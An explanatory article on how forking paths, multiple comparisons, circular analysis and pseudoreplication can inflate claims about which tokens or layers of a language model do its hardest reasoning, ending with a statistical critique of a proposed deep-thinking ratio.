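# The garden of forking paths in claims about where language models think hard

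## What are forking paths, and what does it mean to say where a model thinks hard?

The garden of forking paths is a metaphor in statistics for the choices in an analysis that a researcher would have made differently if the data had come out differently. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, took the name from a story by Jorge Luis Borges and applied it to published research in psychology. It also fits a growing body of research on large language models, in which many researchers make localisation claims. They report that a model does some piece of its work, often its "hardest thinking", at a particular word, in a particular part of the network or at a particular moment. The researchers decide where to look, what counts as hard and how large a signal has to be, and they can do so after seeing the data.

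### One analysis, many possible analyses

The psychology studies relied on p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were operating, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. If there is no real effect, a test that the researcher fixes in advance will still give a significant result about one time in twenty. That rate is calculated over all the datasets that chance could have produced, so it depends on how the researcher would have analyzed each one.

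Gelman and Loken put this in symbols. Let y stand for the data and φ for the details of the analysis, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. A researcher who preregisters φ (fixes it in a dated record before seeing results) computes the test statistic T(y; φ), while one who lets the data suggest the details computes T(y; φ(y)). The second researcher also runs only one test, but other data would have led her to a different test, with its own chance of coming out significant, so the one-in-twenty figure no longer holds.

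Their invented example is a short mathematics test that Democrats and Republicans take in two versions, one about health care and one about the military. The hypothesis is that context matters. An effect among men alone would support it, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect among women alone, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher sees one of these patterns and runs the analysis that fits it without noticing a choice. Two menstrual cycle studies published in *Psychological Science* in 2013 show how natural each path can look. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. Durante and colleagues counted days 7 to 14 and compared them with days 17 to 25. Each team found a significant result under its own rule.

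Forking paths differ from deliberate p-hacking, which *False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018) describes as running many analyses on one dataset and reporting only the significant ones. Simmons, Nelson, Simonsohn and their colleagues had thought this was about as wrong as jaywalking. Gelman and Loken regret the spread of the term "p-hacking" because it implies that researchers did this when they didn't, and because researchers who know they ran only one analysis feel reassured.

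The phrase "undisclosed flexibility" comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). It refers to researchers trying several reasonable options, without malice, and reporting the one that "worked". To demonstrate the problem, the paper reports an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. The result was significant (p = 0.040) and implied that the Beatles song made people nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth. In the paper's simulations, combining four common freedoms raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 60.7%. These were using a second outcome measure, adding participants, controlling for gender, and choosing whether to keep or drop a third condition. The paper's remedy is to disclose every variable, condition and exclusion. Forking paths are harder to disclose because they include analyses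 that nobody ran.

The paths also begin before any statistical test, when researchers choose how to process the data (*Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, a 2018 post on Gelman's blog). With a language model, these choices include how to split the text and which outputs to discard.

A claim reached through forking paths can still be true. Gelman and Loken say that the effects they doubt may be real, and that multiplicity would matter little if effects and samples were large and measurement errors were small. Language model researchers can often get large samples, because they can run a model thousands of times. But they also have far more places to search than a psychologist does, and some of those places will show patterns by chance alone.

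### How a transformer produces a token

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token's place in the text is its token position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from it and adds that update to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block transforms the information at the current position. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software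 draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A reasoning model writes a long working text, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied traces that averaged 4,208 tokens from a model with 48 layers. A trace of that length has about 200,000 combinations of token position and layer.

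The spread of the next-token probabilities is the next-token entropy. If p(w) is the probability of token w, the entropy is H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Two cases show the scale:

- Two candidates with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02 give H = 0.10.
- Four candidates with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give H = 1.28.

High entropy means the model is uncertain which token comes next. Entropy is measured at each position in a text, so the same word, such as "wait", can have high entropy in one sentence and almost none in another.

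Ferrando and colleagues describe several ways to look inside the network. The logit lens skips the later layers and applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, which gives a provisional prediction. In some models these predictions are implausible. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). An accurate probe is evidence that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

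Other methods change a model's activations to see how its output changes. In steering, the researcher adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the activations. Subtracting a "positive sentiment" direction, for instance, can turn the output negative. In activation patching, the researcher takes an activation from one run and puts it into another. If an activation from "Paris is in" goes into a run on "Rome is in" and the prediction flips from "Italy" to "France", that activation carried information that affects the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the activation may still matter, because other components sometimes compensate for the change. Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour.

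### Which token, which layer, which event

Some localisation claims name a token, such as a word on which the answer depends. Some name a layer or a component, as when a researcher reports that a prediction forms only in the late layers. Others name an event, such as a change of strategy halfway through a trace. These need an event definition, a rule for deciding whether the event happened.

Claims about layers also assume that each layer is a functional unit, which may not be true. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts. Single neurons and attention heads, for example, respond to several unrelated things.

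### Stand-ins for hard thinking

Every token passes through the same number of layers, whether it completes a stock phrase or a difficult sum, so the number of layers doesn't show how hard a model is thinking. Researchers have no direct measure of difficulty and use proxies instead.

A popular measure of where a model thinks hard is its uncertainty about the next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed next-token entropy for more than a million tokens and took the top fifth as the points where reasoning could branch. These were typically words such as "wait", "however" and "thus". But Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, show that entropy combines three uncertainties: whether a connective comes next, which connective, and which piece of content. In their worked example, the connective at the start of a new thought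 is highly uncertain, although the content to follow is almost certain (content entropy 0.08). In the middle of a calculation, the content is much less certain (1.34), yet raw entropy is higher at the first position. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds "no consensus" in earlier work on what entropy captures. An alternative is attention entropy, which measures how widely a token draws on its context. According to *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a token can be easy to predict and still draw on a wide context.

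Another stand-in for hard thinking is late settling. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens to find a token's settling depth, the first layer at which the provisional prediction comes close to the final one. They treat tokens that settle late as having taken more thought, and call the share of such tokens "a direct measure of inference-time thinking effort". Calling this measure direct assumes that revision in late layers is effort. In their example trace, "and" and "is" settle early, while answers and the tokens after "+" or "=" settle late.

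In a third approach, the researcher removes or replaces part of a trace, lets the model continue many times and compares the final answers to see whether the edit changed them. This comes closest to measuring what most people mean by a step that matters, though a step can matter a great deal without being difficult.

Trace length is the easiest measure to obtain. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) uses the number of tokens in the thinking section to estimate how much computation the model did, but warns that this is "a coarse proxy". In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), token count is almost unrelated (r = −0.05) to a score for how efficiently the reasoning flows. Length also doesn't show where in the trace the effort went. To locate it, a reader without access to the model's internals can look for words such as "wait" and treat each one as a sign of second thoughts,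 but this assumes that the model's wording reflects its computation.

The word "forking" can be confusing in this literature because it has three meanings. Wang and colleagues call their high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) had already used that name for tokens whose replacement leads to a very different outcome, and it calls its method "Forking Paths Analysis". In one of its examples, a model that writes "2021" as the current year goes on to name Queen Elizabeth as head of state, while a model that writes "2024" names King Charles. A token can meet either definition without meeting the other. Both definitions describe forks in the model's text, whereas Gelman and Loken's forking paths are in the researcher's analysis and would exist even if the text had no forks.

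### Two analysts and one trace

Suppose a model with 40 layers writes, "Three boxes hold 42 pencils. Wait, she gave away 5. That leaves 37." One analyst measures next-token entropy. At "Wait" the model has four options with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 1.28. At "37" it is 0.10. She concludes that the hard step is "Wait", where the model returns to a fact it had passed over. A second analyst measures settling depth. He finds that "Wait" settles at layer 14 and "37" at layer 37, and concludes that the hard step is the subtraction. Neither analyst has made an error, and more runs would not resolve their disagreement, because they measured different things.

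So far the two analysts disagree only about definitions. The forking paths are the different choices each would have made if the numbers had been different. If the highest entropy had fallen on the full stop after "pencils", the first analyst would probably have excluded punctuation, which is a sensible rule, and moved on to the next peak. If "5" had settled last, the second would have written that the hard step was recalling an overlooked fact. Each would still have run one analysis and found a hard step with a plausible explanation.

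Bogdan and colleagues give a real example. They write that which sentences matter most "depends on how we define and measure importance", and they tried two definitions on the same 20 traces. First they interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, 100 times per sentence. Sentences that carry out calculations changed the answers most. Then they let the model finish reasoning, 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it, and kept only the runs where the replacement sentence differed in meaning. This time, sentences that make plans or backtrack had the largest effect. They prefer the second definition, with good reason, because forcing an answer right after an early plan misses any effect that depends on later calculations. Their other measures, which use attention, agree only loosely with the second definition, with rank correlations of about 0.2.

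Even two measures of causal effect can rank the same tokens differently. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) scored each token in 100 chains of mathematical reasoning by how much erasing its internal state lowered the probability of the right answer, and by how much supplying that state alone raised it. Each ranking beat random selection on its own test, but the average rank correlation between them was −0.07, and the overlap between their top 30% of tokens was 0.28. If that figure is the share of one set that also falls in the other, two random selections of 30% would overlap about as much.

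### The choices that every study makes

Researchers also have to choose how many samples to take, which is one of at least eight decisions they must make before they can say where a hard step is. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled a model's answers from each point of a trace. With 20 samples per point, they found it difficult to tell real jumps from noise by eye. With 1,000, the curve was smooth except at a few places where the answers shifted abruptly.

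| Decision | An actual setting |
|---|---|
| Which problems | Ten that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time (Bogdan and colleagues) |
| Which part of the trace | Only sentences before the model has converged on an answer (Bogdan and colleagues) |
| Unit of text | Tokens for one model, sentences for another (Bigelow and colleagues) |
| Number of samples | 200 per point for the main dataset (Bigelow and colleagues) |
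| Which layers count as deep | Roughly the last 15% (Chen and colleagues) |
| Cut-off | Entropy above 0.672 (Wang and colleagues) |
| Which words are mere connectives | Three alternative lists (Papamichalis and Ruane) |
| Comparison | Random tokens, and tokens picked by position alone (Zhao and colleagues) |

Researchers also choose the proxy and, for claims about events, the event definition. All the settings in the table are defensible, but so are many others, and the choice can change the result. For example, Bigelow and colleagues count a shift in the answers as a fork if it exceeds a threshold, and 35 of their questions qualify at 0.15 but only 21 at 0.20. Some researchers check whether such choices affect their results. Chen and colleagues test other values of their two settings, and Papamichalis and Ruane repeat representative measurements with all three word lists, a small step towards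 a multiverse analysis, in which the researcher runs every defensible combination of settings and reports all the results.

A setting can depend on the data without causing a problem. The cut-off of 0.672 is the 80th percentile of Wang and colleagues' sample, so a different sample would have changed the number but not the rule of taking the top fifth. The choice of rule is more of a concern. A researcher might choose the top fifth before looking at any words, or might choose it because the words in it look like turning points, and the finished paper would read the same either way.

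## How often would a search over layers and positions find something by chance?

A researcher looking for where a model thinks hard often has no particular place in mind, so she trains a probe at every layer and at several token positions, then reports the place where it worked best. Suppose her model has 36 layers and she tries 5 positions, such as the last token of the question and the first token of the reasoning trace. She then runs 180 significance tests, one for each combination of layer and position. If the activations held no relevant information anywhere, about 9 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level (180 × 0.05 = 9). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^180, or about 99.99%.

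Brain imaging researchers met this problem decades ago and worked out most of the remedies. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and each voxel gets its own test. With 1,000 voxels, chance alone yields 50 significant results on average, according to Brainder's blog post *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017). One team found "activity" in a dead salmon this way.

### Neighbouring layers repeat each other

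The 180 tests are not independent. Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so most of what a probe reads at layer 20 was already there at layer 19. Suppose the grid behaves like 10 independent tests, as if it consisted of ten blocks of 18 perfectly correlated cells. The chance of at least one false hit is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Correlation leaves the average number of false hits at 9 but clusters them. Six searches in ten produce no significant cells, and the other four produce about 22 each, side by side. Most researchers would find such a band more convincing than nine scattered cells, although both arise by chance.

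A common safeguard is to believe a signal only if it holds for several layers in a row. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested this rule on simulated data with 65 stages, in which a weak signal began at stage 20 and the noise at neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9. Requiring three consecutive stages put the start of the signal at stage 1. They then tested the rule on a real network that predicts the joint structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, after shuffling the labels to remove any real signal. The three-stage rule still reported a signal in 12% to 17% of the shuffled runs. If the layers were independent, the figure would be below 1%, since the chance of three false hits in a row from any given starting layer is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Requiring five stages lowered the rate to between 4% and 7%. Five stages won't be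 right for every model, so researchers have to calibrate the rule on shuffled data from their own.

### The best of many useless probes

A search also exaggerates the size of the effect it finds, because the highest of many noisy scores has usually been raised by chance. This is known as the winner's curse. A probe that only guesses, scored on n items split evenly between "yes" and "no", has an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). For 100 items that is 5 percentage points. The highest of 36 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.1 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 36 such probes, one per layer, would score a little over 60%. With 10,000 items, the standard error is half a point and the best probe would score about 51%.

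| Test items | Standard error | Best of 10 useless probes | Best of 36 | Best of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 57.7% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 52.4% | 53.3% | 54.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 50.8% | 51.1% | 51.4% |

The number of items matters much more than the number of places searched. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derive a general bound in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. If M comparisons produce chance scores with spread σ, the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log M). This bound grows slowly as M increases, and adding items lowers it by shrinking σ.

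More items do not reduce the number of false hits. With 10,000 items, 9 of the 180 useless probes would on average still pass a test at the 5% level. But their accuracy would be only about 51%, which is too low to support a claim about where the model thinks. It is therefore worth looking at the accuracy as well as the p-value.

The table assumes a fixed probe and a fixed set of test items. Many studies instead use cross-validation, which tests a probe on each part of the data after training it on the rest. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that this widens the spread of chance scores, so the simple standard error is too small. The paper addresses this by running the entire pipeline on pure noise and measuring the spread directly.

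*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) measured the winner's curse in 16 language models, using 800 examples per task to probe what the models encode about the letters in a word. The best of 12 layers beat a layer chosen on separate data by only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), 9 of 12 language models scored lower on a separate test split than on the data used to pick the layer, and the two scores differed by 4.3% on average.

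*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models of brain-wave recordings, reports less comforting results. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the final output only because of that choice. In 11 others, the advantage remained when the researchers chose the layer on separate data.

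Using more prompts would fix this error and takes little compute. But it would not settle whether the hard step is "Wait" or "37", because that depends on the definition of hard thinking.

### Choosing a place and measuring it on the same data

The winner's curse is one case of a wider error, which is to use the same data to select a place and to measure the effect there. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this circular analysis, or double dipping, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They examined all 134 functional brain imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%). They did not conclude that those papers were wrong, because the distortion may be small and the main claim may not depend on it.

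Their first demonstration used real scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team first used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the person's task with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When the team selected the voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object only dropped to about 75% and stayed significant, so the circular analysis had made a real effect and a spurious one look equally strong.

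A strict threshold at the selection stage does not prevent this. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside it. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selected region included some voxels at its edge where noise happened to raise the response to A. A language model researcher would make the same mistake if she picked the layer that best separated hard algebra from easy algebra and then used the same traces to report that this layer responds more to hard algebra than to hard geometry.

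Researchers can also choose a token position after looking at a plot of a trace, just as brain researchers can choose a time window after looking at their recordings. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early study that acknowledged this, "Time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves", and commends the disclosure. More often, according to the catalogue, researchers alternate between plots and tests for months until they no longer know which came first.

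*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) made the issue famous. Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had calculated correlations, some above 0.9, between brain activity and personality. They got answers for 53 papers, of which 28 had selected voxels that correlated with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. To show the effect of such selection, Vul and colleagues compared temperatures on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days. The stocks that passed a high threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with temperature.

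Several replies disputed how much of this was new or wrong. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the argument overstated and said it came down to points imagers already knew, including the need to correct for multiple tests. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defended searching the whole brain as a valid single step for finding regions with reliable correlations. Both sides can be right, because a properly corrected search can establish that a correlation exists somewhere even when the figure at the peak is too high.

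Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. The Bonferroni correction protects against false hits, but in a small sample it makes the estimates that pass more exaggerated. In the probe example, it divides the 5% level by 180 tests, which leaves 0.028% per test, so a probe scored on 100 items needs 68 right answers to pass. A layer with a true accuracy of 60% passes in only about 6% of studies, and each of those studies overstates its accuracy by at least 8 points. With 1,000 items, the threshold falls to about 55.5%, and the same layer passes almost every time with little exaggeration.

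Researchers can avoid circularity by selecting on one set of data and measuring on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 32 layers on the training data alone, so the choice could not favour the evaluation sets. Cross-validation also works if the selection is repeated in every round without that round's held-out items. Splitting the data means giving up expensive scanner time in brain imaging, but language model researchers can usually write a fresh test set after they have chosen the layer. If they see the result, choose another layer and test again on the same set, the analysis becomes circular again.

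### A permutation test for the whole grid

A researcher who wants to keep searching can instead use a max-statistic permutation test to estimate how good the best cell would look if there were nothing to find. The test doesn't require guessing the effective number of tests. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) describe it for brain images in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, and it applies directly to a grid of layers and positions. Suppose there are 200 problems with one trace each, half of the traces end in a right answer, and the probes are used to predict which.

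1. Train and score a probe in each of the 180 cells, and note the highest accuracy. Say it is 58%, at layer 22.
2. Shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the 200 traces, which breaks any link between the activations and the outcome.
3. Repeat the whole search with this one set of shuffled labels, using it in every cell.
4. Keep only the highest of the 180 accuracies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 999 maxima, and add the real one to make 1,000.
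6. Count how many of the 1,000 are at least 58%. If there are 120, the corrected p-value is 0.12.

Taken alone, 58% on 200 items has a p-value of about 0.014 and looks like a discovery. The test works because a search produces a false hit somewhere exactly when its largest value crosses the threshold. Using the same shuffle in every cell preserves the correlation between neighbouring layers, so the test doesn't treat a band of 18 cells that move together as 18 independent chances of a false hit. The level that only 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed can also serve as a single threshold for every cell in the grid.

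The list should include the real result, so the smallest possible p-value with 1,000 entries is 0.001. Chance variation in the score must also be similar in every cell. If only half the traces are long enough to reach the fifth position, accuracies there will vary more and most of the maxima will come from that position, which makes a real effect elsewhere harder to detect. Winkler and colleagues recommend standardized statistics for this reason.

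Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied the test to a small language model with 29 layers (counting the input embeddings), looking for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. The score was the chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. With 45 pairs of statements, the best layer after shuffling averaged 0.588, and one shuffle in twenty exceeded 0.664. The real score was 0.938, far above both. On a harder set of 250 pairs, the real score was only 0.638, which would not have stood out from chance with 45 pairs, but none of the 200 shuffles of the larger set matched it.

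The correction can also overturn a result. Earlier work reported that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow, often by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and keeping the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons and two 36-layer models offer 1,296, so larger models have more chances to match. Wider vectors also raise the similarity expected by chance. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both, the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity but survived for measures of which items are each other's nearest neighbours.

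The test accounts only for the search that the researcher repeats in each shuffle. If she also tried three kinds of probe and two ways of averaging tokens, each shuffle has to include all six combinations. It can't include the forking paths that she never took. She can avoid the search by naming one quantity in advance, as *Excess Separability* (2026) does by preregistering a single number, which needs no correction across layers. Computing time is rarely a good reason to skip the shuffles. The same paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop for simple linear probes, although other probes are slower.

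A small p-value also doesn't show that layer 22 is better than layer 21, although a localisation claim usually implies that it is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports how often each layer was selected across 50 different splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was selected in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, so the result is better described as "around layer 30" than "at layer 30". Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend a similar check for causal importance scores, which researchers seldom report with uncertainty estimates. The check involves drawing new datasets from the original one with replacement, rerunning the whole search on each, and measuring how much the result changes.

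### Tokens from one trace are not separate evidence

All of these calculations depend on the number of independent observations. Fifty traces of 4,000 tokens contain 200,000 tokens, and almost any difference will be significant in a test that treats them all as independent. But the tokens of one trace share a problem, a topic, a notation and much of their preceding text. Treating related measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

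If each trace has m tokens and any two tokens in a trace have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the tokens were independent. With m = 4,000 and ρ = 0.1, that factor is about 400. The 200,000 tokens then carry as much information as about 500 independent ones, and a standard error based on the token count is about 20 times too small.

A permutation test must preserve the same structure. When the label belongs to the trace, such as whether its final answer is right, all the tokens of a trace must stay in order and move together. Winkler and colleagues call such a set an exchangeability block. Blocks that are swapped must be the same size, which is easy to arrange with five fixed positions per trace. If the label belongs to the problem, such as hard or easy, and the researcher has sampled many traces per problem, all the traces from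 one problem form a single block. Three hard problems and three easy ones allow only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 however many tokens she collects.

If some traces of a problem succeed and others fail, a researcher can shuffle the outcomes among that problem's traces. This keeps a probe from seeming to predict success merely because it detects which problems are easy.

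Labels that vary from token to token are harder to handle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) compares content words with function words such as "the" by shuffling the two labels across tokens pooled from all its texts. This assumes that tokens from different texts are interchangeable, and if the texts differ, the shuffled results may vary too little. Shuffling within each text is safer, but nearby tokens still resemble each other. Sliding the whole sequence of labels along the text by a random distance addresses much of this problem because it keeps runs of similar labels together.

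It is often simpler to reduce each trace to one number before testing. Chen and colleagues' deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens in a trace that settle late, is one such number. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses one observation per random seed, meaning one complete run of the model, in each test. Attention heads in the same layer all read the same input, so *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) shuffles head labels only within each layer.

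The same blocks determine how to divide data into selection and test sets. Kriegeskorte and colleagues split their scans by whole runs because measurements within a run depend on one another, and Acharya and colleagues kept all examples of a word on the same side of the split. For reasoning traces, all tokens from all traces of a problem belong on the same side. Otherwise a probe can score well on the test set because it was fitted to other tokens from the same problems.

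## Does the layer at which a prediction settles measure effort?

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed the deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens whose predictions settle in late layers. They reported that responses with a higher ratio are more often correct.

The ratio's link with correct answers seems real in the models tested. It is less clear that the ratio measures effort, because it also depends on the settings, the length of the response and how well the logit lens decodes the middle layers.

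### Computing the ratio

The calculation has six steps:

1. At each layer, apply the logit lens to get a provisional prediction for the next token.
2. Measure the distance between this prediction and the final one with the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
3. Keep a running minimum of the distance, starting from the first layer.
4. Find the settling depth, the first layer at which the running minimum is no higher than a threshold g.
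5. Call the token a "deep-thinking token" if its settling depth is at least ρ × L, rounded up. L is the number of layers and ρ is the depth fraction.
6. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of tokens in the response.

If P is the final prediction, Q the provisional one and M their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where H is entropy. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. Chen and colleagues do not name the base, but they presumably used 2, because with natural logarithms the maximum would be 0.69 and one of the thresholds they tried, 0.75, would be meaningless.

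Suppose a model with ten layers is about to write "37" in "That leaves 37", and only three candidates have any probability.

| Layer | "37" | "47" | "the" | Distance from final | Running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

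With g = 0.5, the token settles at layer 8. If ρ is 0.8, the late layers are 8 to 10, so this is a deep-thinking token. If ρ is 0.85, the value in the main experiments, 8.5 rounds up to 9, so the late layers start at layer 9 and the token no longer counts as deep-thinking.

At layer 8 the leading candidate is still "47", so a token can settle before the model's final answer becomes the leading candidate. The distance also rises above the threshold again at layer 9. Chen and colleagues add the running minimum to enforce "a strict notion of settling", but it has no effect, because it first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the distance itself. A rule that required the distance to stay within the threshold would put the settling depth at layer 10.

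### The correlations with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants. Six were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, each run at low, medium and high reasoning levels. The other two were DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each variant answered every question 25 times on four benchmarks: the mathematics contests AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

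Across the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, the ratio's average correlation with accuracy was 0.683 (the paper's text gives 0.687). The best baseline, self-certainty, averaged 0.605. Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability.

The ratio's correlation was negative in two settings, both on AIME 2024: −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level. Five others were positive but below 0.5:

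- GPT-OSS-20B-medium on HMMT 2025 (0.247) and AIME 2025 (0.161)
- GPT-OSS-20B-low on AIME 2025 (0.373)
- GPT-OSS-120B-low on HMMT 2025 (0.305)
- DeepSeek-R1-70B on AIME 2024 (0.430)

All seven weak results come from the mathematics contests, which are small samples. Each AIME set has 30 problems, while GPQA-Diamond has 198, and every correlation on GPQA-Diamond was above 0.7.

### Five points per correlation

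To calculate each correlation, Chen and colleagues sorted the responses by their ratio, divided them into five equal bins and compared the bins' average accuracies, so each r is based on five points. For five unrelated points, r has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(5 − 1) = 0.5, so values such as 0.4 or −0.6 could easily occur by chance. To be significant at the 5% level, r must be above about 0.88 or below about −0.88. Twelve of the 32 correlations meet this threshold, all of them positive, while chance alone would produce one or two. Averaging the results over 30 random seeds may have reduced the noise, but Chen and colleagues do not report how much r varied between seeds.

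Binning also makes the relationship look much stronger than it is for single responses, because averaging removes the variation inside each bin. Suppose accuracy rises in equal steps across five equal-sized bins, from 60% in the lowest to 70% in the highest. The five averages lie on a straight line, so r is 1. But a single response is either right or wrong, so correctness has a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35) = 0.477 across responses, compared with only 0.035 across the bin averages. The correlation between a response's bin and its correctness is therefore 0.035 / 0.477, or about 0.07. A ratio this weakly correlated with correctness would be a poor guide to whether a particular response is right.

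Chen and colleagues do not say whether a bin mixes responses to different questions. If it does, the ratio might correlate with accuracy only because responses to easy questions have higher ratios.

The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single correlation. If the 32 signs were independent coin flips, 30 or more would be positive about once in eight million tries. They are not independent, because all the variants answered the same questions and the three reasoning levels of a GPT-OSS model share the same weights. But a few lucky settings would not easily explain the results, because the average correlation is positive for each of the four sets of weights, from 0.48 for Qwen3 to 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B, and for each of the four benchmarks, from 0.43 for AIME 2024 to 0.88 for GPQA-Diamond.

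The evidence that the ratio beats self-certainty is weaker. The ratio has the higher correlation in all eight comparisons on AIME 2025 but in only 12 of the other 24. Its higher average depends on two settings in which self-certainty had correlations of about −0.5. Without them, self-certainty's average would be very slightly higher.

### Settings and the data behind them

Chen and colleagues compared three values of g and four of ρ on GPQA-Diamond, using GPT-OSS-20B at the high reasoning level. They concluded that g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85 strike "an ideal balance". The main results include the same model and benchmark, and their correlation of 0.992 is the highest of all 32. Unless Chen and colleagues had fixed the settings beforehand and ran the comparison only as a check, they chose the settings on data that they also used to evaluate the method, which is the circularity that Kriegeskorte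 and colleagues described in brain imaging. Either way, the effect is limited, because the ratio still averages 0.62 without GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.56 for self-certainty.

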